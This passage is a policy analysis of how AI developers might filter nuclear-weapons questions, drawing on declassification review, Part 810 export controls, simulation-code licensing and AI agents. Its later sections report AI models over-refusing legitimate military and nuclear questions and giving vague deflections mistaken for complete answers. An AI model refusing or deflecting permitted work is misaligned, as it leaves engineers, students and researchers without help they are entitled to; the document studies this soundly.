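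Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models, partly because smaller developers lack the large companies' informal contacts with officials. They also wonder whether controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct secrets. The alternative would be to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

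### How well machines do the reviewers' work

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In September 1979, federal auditors reported in *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* that the Energy Department had wrongly declassified about 6 percent of one group of documents it rechecked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) describes a much later check, in which department reviewers examined over 2.5 million declassified pages at the National Archives and found only nine with classified information. The two rates are not comparable, because an error rate depends heavily on the documents sampled and many of the archive's pages probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

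The most detailed published results on machine review come from the State Department. Its diplomatic cables fall under the executive order on ordinary secrets, which generally requires declassification after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep a record secret. The department had already tried complex keyword searches to help its reviewers, but the American Historical Association writes that the gains from such searches could not keep up with the growing number of records.

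The department then trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. A department official told Government Executive (2023) that the model agreed with human reviewers about 96 percent of the time.

The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. In the review of the 1998 cables, a score below 0.10 meant that the model would release the cable and a score above 0.90 meant that it would keep it secret. People read everything in between. At first the model was confident about 61 percent of the cables. Reviewers checked a small random sample, the team retrained the model on the results, and the figure rose to about 92 percent. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, give the agreement rates for the second round of checks:

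| The model's decision | Cables checked | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Keep secret | 405 | 58.1% |

The 99.5 percent is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers and the model together released 98 percent of the 1998 cables. A program that released everything unread would have matched the final decisions 98 percent of the time. The hard part was finding the few cables that needed protection. Agreement on those was low, which Stehle and colleagues traced partly to reviewers misreading the guidance. Reviewers checked every cable that the model marked to keep secret, but they had to read only about 20 percent of all the cables.

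In an earlier analysis of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables, with a false positive rate below 11 percent. The researchers also found many cables that officials had classified without good reason or had wrongly left unclassified. A model trained on human decisions can learn mistakes like these along with the rules.

By June 2024 the State Department's model had reviewed 450,000 cables. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) explains that people remain involved by design, to check quality, read the cables the model classifies with low confidence, and notice when topics change. A nuclear filter would need the same human oversight, because people's questions change with the news and technology.

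Sandia National Laboratories ran an experiment closer to nuclear weapons, testing how a machine's suggestions affect classification reviewers. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, first gave 14 participants short excerpts from documents about one weapon system, with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. Correct suggestions made the reviewers more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate. Most worryingly, accuracy on secret text fell by 25 percent, compared with no suggestion, when a machine-learning system wrongly labeled the text as unclassified and displayed the terms behind its score. There was no significant drop when the wrong label came without an explanation.

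In the Sandia experiment, an explanation made a wrong answer more persuasive, so explanations from an AI could mislead reviewers as well as help them. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), which tested language models on finding internal government deliberations in documents, argues that useful explanations would improve reviewers' work.

A second Sandia experiment used full documents of up to 113 pages and a system built from the rules in a classification guide. For secret documents, correct suggestions doubled the reviewers' accuracy and cut their review time by 42 percent on average. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, possibly because the reviewers could consult the guide on screen. But reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than those who correctly rejected it. Only seven people took part, so these figures are rough. Stites and colleagues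 withheld the reviewers' absolute accuracy for security reasons, so outsiders know only how much the system changed it.

### From finished documents to conversations

These systems all sort finished documents. A conversation with a chatbot differs in several ways:

| | Classification reviewer | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Text to judge | A finished document | A request, a partial answer or a growing conversation |
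| Main question | Does the text reveal a fact listed as secret? | Would the answer help someone obtain a weapon? |
| Person asking | Does not affect whether a fact is secret | Matters a great deal, but is mostly unknown |
| Combined facts | Can matter, under a guide or the director's decision | Can matter, but may build up over many turns |
| Time available | Up to 90 days for a new question | Often seconds |
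| Checks on mistakes | Sample reviews and formal challenges | The company's own tests and users' complaints |

The most important difference is in the main question. If someone asked a model for help making weapons material, a reviewer who saw only the user's messages would usually have to mark them unclassified, because a question seldom reveals a secret. The reviewer might also pass the model's reply if it drew only on published methods. A filter that copied the reviewer perfectly would miss both the request and the reply. It might also block a historian who quoted a secret that had been in print for decades.

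Guides also contain no instructions for judging why someone wants a fact. A filter has to use other signs, such as whether the user wants a general explanation or a working procedure, and whether the questions fit the user's stated purpose.

Other parts of the reviewers' practice transfer more easily. A developer can write narrow entries with examples of what to allow and what to block, instead of banning a word like "plutonium". It can check random samples of the filter's decisions, including conversations the filter allowed, and invite users to challenge mistakes. It can also copy the State Department's middle category and send uncertain conversations to a person. That person would usually be a company employee without access to the guides, and no official would have to answer the employee's questions within 30 days.

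## Enrichment, reprocessing and reactor simulation, where civilian and weapons knowledge overlap

An AI developer without access to the classification guides could build a filter from the lists of subjects in Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The filter would block subjects the regulation presumes secret and allow answers on those it presumes open. This would work tolerably well for medicine and most of physics, but it would fail for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The regulation presumes that reprocessing technology is open unless it reveals classified production rates or inventories, even though separating plutonium is one of the hardest steps toward a bomb.

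US law also restricts some unclassified nuclear information, because sharing it can still be harmful. The most important of these rules is a regulation called Part 810, which requires Americans to get permission before giving certain kinds of help to foreign nuclear programs. Information covered by such rules is called export-controlled. Classification and export-control rules often treat different subjects as sensitive, and the differences are most instructive in enrichment, reprocessing and reactor simulation.

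### Enrichment

Enrichment companies make the fuel for most of the world's power reactors. Their engineers have good reason to ask about enrichment, as do the utilities that buy the fuel, the inspectors who visit the plants, and students learning where reactor fuel comes from.

Civilian enrichment technology has already spread to weapons work. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program.

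Part 1045 excludes enrichment technology from the parts of the civilian fuel cycle it treats as open, but general descriptions of the technology are still open, while details of critical steps are secret. Much of a plant's ordinary engineering fits neither category. Only the guides show where a general description ends and a critical detail begins, so a developer who adopts this distinction has to guess where to apply it.

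Private companies can work with secret enrichment technology if they hold an access permit from the Energy Department. In return, a permit holder must agree to license its resulting enrichment patents to the government at reasonable royalties, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The people with the best reasons to discuss critical details therefore already have an approved place to do so, outside public chatbots.

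Part 810 requires a company to get the energy secretary's specific permission before sharing unclassified, nonpublic enrichment technology with any foreign country, even an ally. The secretary can approve a transfer only if the other government gives written nonproliferation assurances and the recipient accepts the equipment under conditions that do not let it copy the plant without authorization.

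### The laser process that became secret

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and the American company USEC acquired the technology. The Australian and American governments signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 so that the companies could develop it in the United States. Both governments classified the technology in June 2001, according to Silex's account in Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*.

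The Energy Department declared that certain privately generated information about an enrichment process was Restricted Data. Officials said the process, reputedly cheaper than existing methods, could make enrichment easier for weapons as well as for power plants, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). The owners did not contest the decision. Since 1998, the department has had to publish a public notice in such cases, and this decision led to the first one.

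Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, later described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction. In it, the head of the department's Office of Classification recalled at least one similar decision about another laser separation technology. A former head of the office recalled that the government had also considered some of a private company's laser fusion work classified in the early 1970s. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission had asked "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been demonstrated, so that it could advise on classification. These are mostly officials' recollections, but they suggest that the government has long watched private separation research, though it has seldom formally used its power.

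The 1972 notice is relevant to AI systems that help with original research. The commission wanted to hear from inventors once their ideas worked, because a demonstrated process is far more useful to a weapons program than a speculative one. A model that helps an engineer get a speculative separation method to work could therefore produce information that officials would classify. Unlike Silex and its American partner, which had lawyers and a relationship with two governments, an anonymous user with a promising idea may not know that they need to report it.

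Blocking every mention of SILEX, a laser enrichment process, would be a poor response. Global Laser Enrichment holds exclusive rights to use the process on uranium, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, and has proposed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would re-enrich uranium left over from an old government plant there, which the company agreed in 2016 to buy in a deal covering more than 200,000 metric tonnes. Neighbors, investors and local reporters will have questions about licensing, jobs and safety, all of which can be answered without revealing secrets.

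### Reprocessing

France has a reprocessing industry, and researchers in other countries study the chemistry to recycle fuel or reduce the volume of dangerous waste. Interest is also growing in the United States. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a streamlined licensing path for reprocessing plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs*. If companies apply for licenses, many more engineers, regulators and local residents will have legitimate questions about a subject that few Americans worked on for decades.

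Used fuel is so radioactive that people cannot handle it without heavy shielding. This radioactivity partly protects the plutonium in the fuel. Reprocessing removes that protection, which matters if a government with a civilian plant later wants weapons.

The presumption of openness exists because the chemistry has already spread. The American releases of the 1950s included much of the basic chemistry, and India then built its own reprocessing plant and used it to separate the plutonium for its 1974 test. The chemistry is now in textbooks in many languages, and an attempt to make it secret again would not be credible. Because the presumption rests on the fact that secrecy would no longer work, it is weak evidence of how much a capable assistant could help someone trying to build a plant.

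The export rules treat reprocessing as strictly as enrichment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities requiring specific authorization* puts both on a short list of activities for which Americans need the energy secretary's specific permission, whatever the destination. The list also includes heavy water production, the manufacture of plutonium fuel, and production reactors, which countries build mainly to make plutonium. A developer who used only this list would group reprocessing with enrichment, while one who used only the classification lists would group it with ordinary reactor engineering.

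Hospitals depend on molybdenum-99, which decays into the most widely used imaging isotope. Producers can extract it from enriched uranium that has been in a reactor, a process that resembles small-scale reprocessing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* includes an exception that lets Americans help foreign producers without individual permission, provided that the work does not also recover the enriched uranium or use significant reprocessing components. A filter could likewise consider what a user wants to recover and with what kind of equipment, since the chemistry alone would not distinguish a hospital supplier from a weapons program.

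### Reactor and radiation-transport codes

Nuclear engineers use computer programs, called codes, to predict how neutrons and other radiation move through a reactor, a shield or a patient. One of the most widely used is MCNP, from Los Alamos. It simulates a very large number of particles and uses random numbers to decide what happens to each. This is called the Monte Carlo method. SCALE, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a suite of programs for reactor physics, shielding and similar work.

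The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), a government center at Oak Ridge, distributes both MCNP and SCALE. By December 2024 it had more than 15,000 active customers in over 100 countries (Valentine, 2024, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*). Since 2010 it had sent out over 28,000 copies of MCNP and 12,000 of SCALE, and 266 universities had obtained software from it. Nearly all of these users presumably do ordinary civilian work, such as designing a cask for used fuel or checking the dose in a treatment room.

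The same calculations are useful for a plutonium production reactor or a weapon. The codes are unclassified, and so are most results about civilian reactors. If someone with a clearance uses one of the codes to model a real warhead, the input and results are classified. Whether the work is classified therefore depends on what the user models, which neither the program's name nor the general method reveals.

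Because codes can serve such different purposes, officials control who receives them. Part 810 counts computer codes as technical data if they can directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material. All versions of MCNP are under Part 810, and the Energy Department extended the same control to SCALE in February 2023. Anyone who wants a copy has to go through several checks, which RSICC describes on its website:

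- Applicants register with the address of the organization they belong to and disclose their citizenships.
- They write a detailed statement of what they will use the code for, in the first person, because regulators want the individual's purpose and not just the organization's.
- They must declare any planned use for fuel-cycle plants, ships or spacecraft.
- The center runs an export control review and a nonproliferation review before granting a license.

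The license covers one person, one organization and the stated use, so someone who changes jobs or projects has to apply again. The center must review intended uses even for people working inside the United States. Valentine notes that the FBI and other federal investigators have used its licensing records. Citizens of countries outside an approved list may sometimes get access to the code only on the center's own cloud server. Applicants who are not US persons need NNSA's approval to get the source code, the human-readable form that a programmer can modify. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises non-US citizens to request the version without source code.

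This is a useful model for AI developers because it does not depend on secrecy. Tens of thousands of copies are in use, and the government still knows who asked for each one and why. But anyone can download OpenMC, an open-source program that does many of the same calculations, without stating a purpose, and a licensed user can lie. The center can at least check whether the claimed employer exists, which an AI developer filtering anonymous conversations cannot do.

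### How Part 810 controls help as well as information

The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) sets out the current version of Part 810, the first thorough update since 1986. Part 810 applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly takes part in making special nuclear material abroad, and to transfers of the related technology. "Assistance" includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. This definition is much closer to what a chatbot provides than anything in the secrecy rules, which cover only whether a document reveals a classified fact.

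The rule sorts activities by subject and destination. Companies can help approved destinations with most civilian reactor technology without individual permission, though they have to report what they did. They need individual permission for enrichment, reprocessing and the other sensitive activities, even in approved destinations. The energy secretary added Thailand in April 2026, bringing the approved list to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Since 2015, companies have needed individual permission for any country not on that list, whereas the regulation previously required it only for countries it named.

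Even within the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that employee's country, but citizens, permanent residents and some refugees can share it freely among themselves. To copy this rule, an AI company would need to know its users' citizenship, and few would want to collect that information.

No permission under Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers classified information, or help that a person knows, or has reason to know, is intended for designing, developing, making or testing a nuclear explosive. Such help is excluded because of its purpose, regardless of which country is involved or how harmless the technical subject is.

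Part 810 does not cover uranium mining, most fusion technology, or medical isotope production that involves no special nuclear material. It also exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These last two exemptions protect universities and publishers, but they create the same gap as the classification rules, because a published paper on reprocessing can be sent anywhere.

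The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* qualifies the exemption in a way that matters for AI. When a company asks about giving a foreign customer seminars based on published documents, the department answers that the published information is exempt, but that interpretation or analysis of it may be controlled if it is not also public. A consultant who explained which published method suited a customer's plant could therefore need permission, even though every source was publicly available.

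A chatbot often does the same job as that consultant. Part 810 does not mention AI, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers a chatbot's answers. Anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question, so perhaps its answer counts as generally accessible information. But an answer written for one user's circumstances did not exist until that user asked, and nobody else may ever see it. An AI developer could ask the department whether its chatbot's answers are covered. The department normally gives such advice within 30 days, though only a written opinion from its general counsel is binding unless the secretary authorizes another.

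Even if the law doesn't apply, some of its reasoning is useful for judging a model's answers. Before approving a sensitive transfer, the secretary considers how significant the help would be compared with what the country can already do, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere. Repeating a paragraph from an encyclopedia adds little, but correcting a user's work for hours might add a lot, even if every correction is based on public sources.

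### Other controls on unclassified information

In 1982, Congress was worried about terrorism and told the Energy Department to protect some information that officials could not classify but that might help people steal nuclear material, sabotage a plant or make a weapon illegally. This category, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, covers facility designs, security measures and formerly secret weapons information if releasing them could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect by making such acts significantly more likely.

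According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), the category applies only to government information about atomic energy defense programs. A university's research on reprocessing would normally fall outside it, as do documents that are already widely available. A related category protects security details at commercial nuclear plants.

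A commenter on the 2008 rule raised the concern that a determined criminal might ask a librarian to help find an obscure report. The department replied that if anyone can find the report at a library, "with or without help", it is public and the rule cannot protect it. That made sense for librarians, who can locate a report but usually cannot explain its engineering. The reasoning is weaker for chatbots, because a language model can also explain the report and compare it with many others.

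The international lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that formed in response to India's 1974 test. One covers equipment and technology made especially for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial applications. Both are public, so a developer can use them to learn which equipment governments consider sensitive. But they were written so that exporters and customs officers could check what needs a license, and many items on the dual-use list are common in factories. A filter that blocked every conversation about a listed item would block much of industrial engineering.

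US agencies divide responsibility for such controls. The Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles reactor equipment and materials, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items. The law firm Steptoe points out that one nuclear project can come under all three. A chatbot conversation about building a plant could likewise move between the agencies' subjects in a few messages.

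It is unclear whether a model's answer counts as an export. A Just Security article argues that export rules suit separate transfers between known parties and fit poorly with systems that generate endless new answers for users who may be anonymous. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a regulated item. Both pieces mainly concern military and dual-use rules rather than Part 810.

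The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in June that a Commerce Department letter had treated remote access to an AI model as a controlled release. Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a pending bill would give it authority over some remote access. The dispute concerns access to a model as a whole, so it would not settle whether explaining reprocessing is nuclear assistance. But the letter shows that agencies may try to apply older export law to AI before Congress has decided whether they can.

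### When an AI agent runs the simulation

A chatbot can describe what MCNP does, but the user still has to learn to use it. An AI agent, a language model that can use software and act on the results, can do much of the work itself. It can write the input file describing the object, materials and radiation source, run the program, and correct the file and rerun it if there are errors. It can then plot the results and suggest changes.

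Researchers have built many such agents in the past two years. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that agents connected to Monte Carlo programs now prepare input files, run simulations and process the results for reactors, radiation shielding and medical physics. In particle physics, a multi-agent system at China's Institute of High Energy Physics carries out a whole data analysis from a plain-language question, with a success rate above 90 percent.

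Several agents work with reactor codes. *MOOSEnger* (2026) describes one for MOOSE, a family of simulation tools from Idaho National Laboratory, and evaluates it on 200 plain-language requests, 25 for each of eight kinds of problem. *AutoSAM* (2026) presents an agent that looks up relevant material in documents and then writes input files for SAM, a code for analyzing advanced reactors. MooseAgent, cited in *PHITSBench* (2026), was a 2025 attempt to automate MOOSE with several cooperating agents.

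*PHITSBench* tests whether models can write inputs for PHITS, a Japanese program that simulates particles and radiation. It scores the inputs by running them, which is stricter than checking whether they look right because one mistake can stop a simulation or ruin its result. An agent can also use the results as feedback. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026) builds agent workflows around PHITS, which medical physicists use to study radiation therapy.

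These tools could be very useful in nuclear safety and medicine, where specialists spend days preparing and debugging inputs. But the need for that skill has also been a modest barrier to misuse. An agent lowers that barrier because the user no longer needs to know the program's input language or recognize why a run failed, and may be able to try many variations in the time it once took to set up one.

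These benchmarks measure performance on civilian and general physics problems, where researchers can compare the answers with known results, so they are not evidence that an agent could design a weapon. A simulation can run without errors and still give physically wrong results, and someone without experimental data or expert colleagues may not notice. A weapons program also needs nuclear material, which no simulation provides. The more plausible concern is that an agent could help people who already have some expertise and facilities work faster and make fewer mistakes.

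The law is also harder to apply to an agent. Export controls may exempt an explanation of a public method, but they are less likely to exempt a new calculation for a user's own design, because that calculation is unpublished. If the design is for a weapon, the result would fit the definition of Restricted Data.

Licensing creates a more everyday problem. RSICC requires license holders to prevent anyone else from accessing the software, and even computer staff who could open it must be licensed for that exact version. It also forbids posting the software or its manuals on the internet. Its published rules do not mention AI agents. If a licensed engineer lets a commercial agent read the source code or manual on the AI company's servers, the company's staff might gain unlicensed access. An agent that runs on the engineer's own approved computer and sends only harmless text outside would raise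 fewer questions. Engineers and AI companies would both benefit from clear guidance.

A filter for agents also has to examine the files, commands and results, because the important information is there and not in the conversation. The user may write a few ordinary sentences while the agent produces long files of numbers. The filter, or a separate check before each run, has to assess what the simulation represents. For open-source codes with no licensing center, that may be the only check.

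### What treatment each subject suggests

The table gives a starting point for a public chatbot whose users are mostly anonymous. "Review" means the system either holds the answer for a stronger model or a person to check, or asks the user to verify their identity.

| Subject | Legal status | Other controls | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, history and policy of enrichment | Presumed open | None if already public | Answer |
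| Unpublished engineering of an enrichment plant | Uncertain without the guides | Specific permission for every foreign country | Review |
| Critical enrichment steps, including classified laser technology | Presumed secret | Access permit for private companies | Block |
| Published reprocessing chemistry | Presumed open | None if already public | Answer in general terms |
| Help designing or running a reprocessing plant | Presumed open, except classified production rates and inventories | Specific permission for every foreign country | Review |
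| Extracting and using medical isotopes | Mostly open | Part 810 if special nuclear material is involved, with an exception for molybdenum-99 | Answer |
| Simulating civilian reactors, shielding or medical doses | Presumed open | Licenses for some codes | Answer |
| Simulating a reactor intended mainly to make plutonium | Depends on the details | Specific permission for every foreign country | Review |
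| Simulating a nuclear explosive | Presumed secret | Part 810 allows no permission | Block |
| Security at nuclear sites | Often unclassified but protected | Limits on sharing | Answer in general terms |

The row on published reprocessing chemistry is likely to annoy specialists. A student of nuclear chemistry could object that the law presumes the subject is open, that the university library has the textbooks, and that a vague answer is useless for an exam. A developer could reply that a model, unlike a library, can adapt a method to the reader's materials and fix the reader's mistakes. Both points are reasonable, so "general terms" should mean roughly what a good textbook explains: what the process achieves, why each stage exists, and how countries have used it, but not a working procedure for a particular facility. This limit would still inconvenience some legitimate researchers, and a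 company that can verify where they work should give them more detail.

Plant-level help with reprocessing is harder to judge. The case for blocking it outright is that the possible harm is severe and real plant engineers can get help from colleagues, suppliers and lawyers instead. But the United States is trying to license such plants, and a company preparing an application may want AI help with thousands of pages of safety analysis. Review is better than a ban if the AI company can check who the customer is and what the project is for, much as the center at Oak Ridge does. If a user won't provide that information, the AI company should usually refuse. The same reasoning applies to unpublished enrichment engineering, but the AI company should be slower to approve it because more of it may turn out to be secret.

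Part 810 defines a production reactor by its purpose, as one "especially designed or used primarily for" making plutonium or another weapons-usable material. All uranium-fueled power reactors make some plutonium, and a student may need to calculate how much for a lesson on used fuel. A historian may want to understand the reactors of the Manhattan Project. Neither needs a design optimized for making weapons-usable material, and a request for one deserves scrutiny even if the user never mentions weapons.

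An agent may need stricter rules than a chatbot on the same subject. Explaining in a paragraph why a production reactor differs from a power reactor is ordinary education, while running hundreds of simulations to improve a production reactor is engineering help. A developer could allow the explanation for anyone and require review before the first simulation. This would be a small burden on civilian users, provided the check can recognize an ordinary power reactor, shield or treatment room from the input file and let the work continue without delay.

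## Legitimate questions in medicine, physics and energy that resemble weapons questions

Any rule that blocks or reviews questions about weapons material will also affect people who mention plutonium for ordinary reasons. Much of their vocabulary sounds alarming to an outsider. Reactor operators call a reactor "critical" when it is running steadily, and they call a material that absorbs neutrons a "poison". Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for cases where a model or filter rejects a legitimate request.

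### Who asks, and in what words

| Who asks | Words shared with weapons work | What usually marks the question as civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor engineers and students | Criticality, enrichment, plutonium, chain reaction | A steadily running reactor, a safety limit or a textbook problem |
| Medical physicists and isotope producers | Highly enriched uranium, target, irradiation, yield | A patient, a dose or the supply of a named medical isotope |
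| Academic and fusion physicists | Implosion, ignition, compression, tritium | A laboratory machine, a published experiment or the price of electricity |
| Safeguards inspectors and arms control analysts | Diversion, breakout, weapons-grade, undeclared plant | Detecting, counting or verifying, often under a named treaty |
| Historians and journalists | Bomb, test, warhead, espionage | People, dates, decisions and sources |

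Students' questions are usually the easiest to recognize. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,239 nuclear engineering questions built around a textbook. One asks how much natural uranium is needed to make a given amount of enriched fuel. Although it mentions enrichment and uranium-235 and gives no purpose, a lecturer would recognize it as homework because it asks for a single number that follows from a standard formula.

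Questions from inspectors and arms control analysts are harder to recognize as legitimate because their work requires them to think about how a government might cheat. For example, they publish estimates of "breakout" time, which is how long a government would need to make enough material for a weapon if it rushed. Knowing how inspectors notice missing material also helps someone hide it. A filter can allow explanations of published inspection methods and still block requests for advice on defeating them at a particular plant.

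Historians and journalists mostly want to know who decided what, and when. Some historical details can be harmful, since the designs of retired weapons are still secret. But a filter that reacts to the subject alone will flag many people who are just following the news, as Anthropic found with its own filter.

### Medical isotopes

Doctors in the United States use technetium-99m in tens of thousands of scans a day. It comes from molybdenum-99, half of which decays in under three days. Hospitals therefore can't stockpile it, and an unplanned reactor shutdown on another continent can soon force them to postpone scans. Pharmacists, hospital managers and health reporters have good reason to ask about reactors, shipping and the pieces of uranium, called targets, that producers place in reactors to make molybdenum-99.

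Government policy has brought discussion of medical isotope production closer to weapons vocabulary. Nonproliferation officials wanted producers to stop using highly enriched uranium, and in 2012 Congress passed a law to phase out American exports of it for isotope production and to support domestic producers that don't use it. NNSA runs the support program. The major suppliers have since switched to low-enriched uranium. A well-informed question about this history could easily mention highly enriched uranium, exports, a reactor and NNSA within two sentences.

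Medical questions can also involve uranium-233 or plutonium. Researchers are testing actinium-225 against several cancers, and one source of it is uranium-233, a special nuclear material, that the US government made during the Cold War. In the 1970s, surgeons implanted some pacemakers that ran on a form of plutonium unsuited to bombs, and a hospital that finds one in a patient today needs to know whom to call.

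Nearly all these questions are about dose, supply, price, policy or disposal, so a filter can let them through without knowing who is asking. The difficult ones come from inside the production plants, where the most useful sign, as in the export rules, is whether the user wants to recover the isotope or the uranium. Few organizations produce molybdenum-99 on a large scale, so an AI company could realistically check whether a customer is one of them.

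### Inertial fusion

Inertial fusion works by compressing a small capsule of fuel. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a capsule than its lasers had delivered. The government built the facility mainly to help maintain US warheads without nuclear tests, but companies such as Xcimer and Focused Energy now hope to use inertial fusion to generate electricity.

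Weapons scientists and energy companies both research inertial fusion, and words like "implosion", "ignition" and "yield" appear in the titles of open papers on it. The official rules are less helpful here than in medicine, because inertial fusion is on neither of the lists in Part 1045. Officials declassified much of the field in 1993, but some of it is still classified.

Most questions contain a good clue to their purpose. Fusion energy researchers depend on a very large machine, so they ask how often it can fire, how long its optics last and what the electricity would cost. If someone asks instead how the same physics would work in an explosive without the machine, the question is no longer about fusion energy, even if the vocabulary is the same.

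A doctoral student asking how a material behaves under extreme pressure might mention neither a laser nor a weapon, so a filter couldn't use either word to judge the question's purpose. The model could ask which experiment the data are for and point to published measurements, while the company could limit new calculations to users whose institution it has checked. Answering would take an honest student a few seconds, but the question would be weak protection by itself because the model can't verify the reply.

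### Why a list of forbidden words fails

The simplest kind of filter flags any message that contains a word on a list. Consider two invented requests:

- "Our hospital's molybdenum-99 comes from uranium targets in a research reactor. Why did producers give up highly enriched uranium, and who takes the used targets?"
- "I have used uranium targets from a research reactor that makes molybdenum-99. Write a complete procedure for recovering the highly enriched uranium with the equipment in my workshop."

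Both messages contain the same nuclear terms, so a filter based on a list of those terms has to flag both or neither. They differ in purpose, since the hospital wants to understand its supply while the second user wants the uranium. They also differ in how specific the answer must be. A few sentences of policy history would satisfy the hospital, but the second user is asking for instructions tailored to particular equipment. Adding "procedure" to the list would not help, because hospitals and reactor operators routinely work from written procedures.

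A filter has to account for how words relate to each other, including who has the material, what the user wants to do with it and how detailed the answer would be. Language models can do this much better than a word list, but they can also give single words too much weight. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who wants to "kill" threads, which are tasks running inside a program. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on US military doctrine, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent".

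Mistaken refusals may be a worse problem in long tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) includes routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, whose language only sounds dangerous. It warns that a model with good judgment on simple tasks may over-refuse on complex ones. An agent running a reactor simulation has many steps where a mistaken refusal could ruin the job.

### What tests of over-refusal have found

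Researchers have built several general benchmarks for over-refusal. XSTest has 450 prompts, a mix of harmless ones that sound dangerous and similar ones that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as saturated on its *XSTest* page, which usually means the best models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a set of 580 prompts, 340 of them safe, and a second set that tests longer conversations.

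OR-Bench is much larger, with more than 80,000 prompts according to *Forbidden Science* (2025). Among the 32 models tested on it, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. This trade-off may be avoidable. *BioTIER* (2026) describes FalseReject, a project that reduced over-refusal without loss of safety by training models to reason through requests in a structured way.

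Knight and colleagues point out that most such benchmarks concentrate on subjects like discrimination, violence and fraud. Their own, FORTRESS, covers national security and public safety. Experts at Scale AI wrote 500 prompts that try to get harmful help from a model and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 1,235 pairs and compared English with Korean. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote them, choosing common questions that they expected models to refuse.

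| Test | Legitimate prompts | Models | Share of legitimate prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 500 | 26 | 4.3% on average, ranging from 0.6% to 21.8% |
| ROK-FORTRESS, in English | 1,235 | 14 | 7.0% for models with private weights, 4.6% for models with published weights |
| Veterans' military questions | 221 | 31 public models | From 25.8% to 98.2% |

Much of the difference between these tests probably comes from the choice of questions. In one harmless nuclear prompt in ROK-FORTRESS, someone whose friend heard about a homemade bomb factory asks which regulations prevent such things. The prompt contains no specialist vocabulary, so a model that answers it might still refuse an isotope chemist. The veterans deliberately looked for questions that models would refuse, so their figures are a poor guide to how often models refuse an average soldier's question.

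FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. But they also reported that one of their own models refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions.

The study separates refusals from deflections, in which a model gives a vague answer or changes the subject. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent of the veterans' questions and deflected another 12.8 percent. GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent and hardly ever deflected. An engineer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but may mistake a deflection for a complete answer.

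FitzGerald and colleagues also had three models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the best 1,500. The results on the two sets were closely correlated, but every model answered a larger share of the variations. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, answered 39.2 percent of the originals and 53.7 percent of the variations. A developer that tests a nuclear filter only on prompts that people or models wrote for the test may likewise underestimate how often the filter blocks questions from real specialists.

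A model's refusal rate on one test also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest over-refusal score on FORTRESS and answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model. But on ARMOR 2025 it refused questions in nine categories of doctrine, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost nothing.

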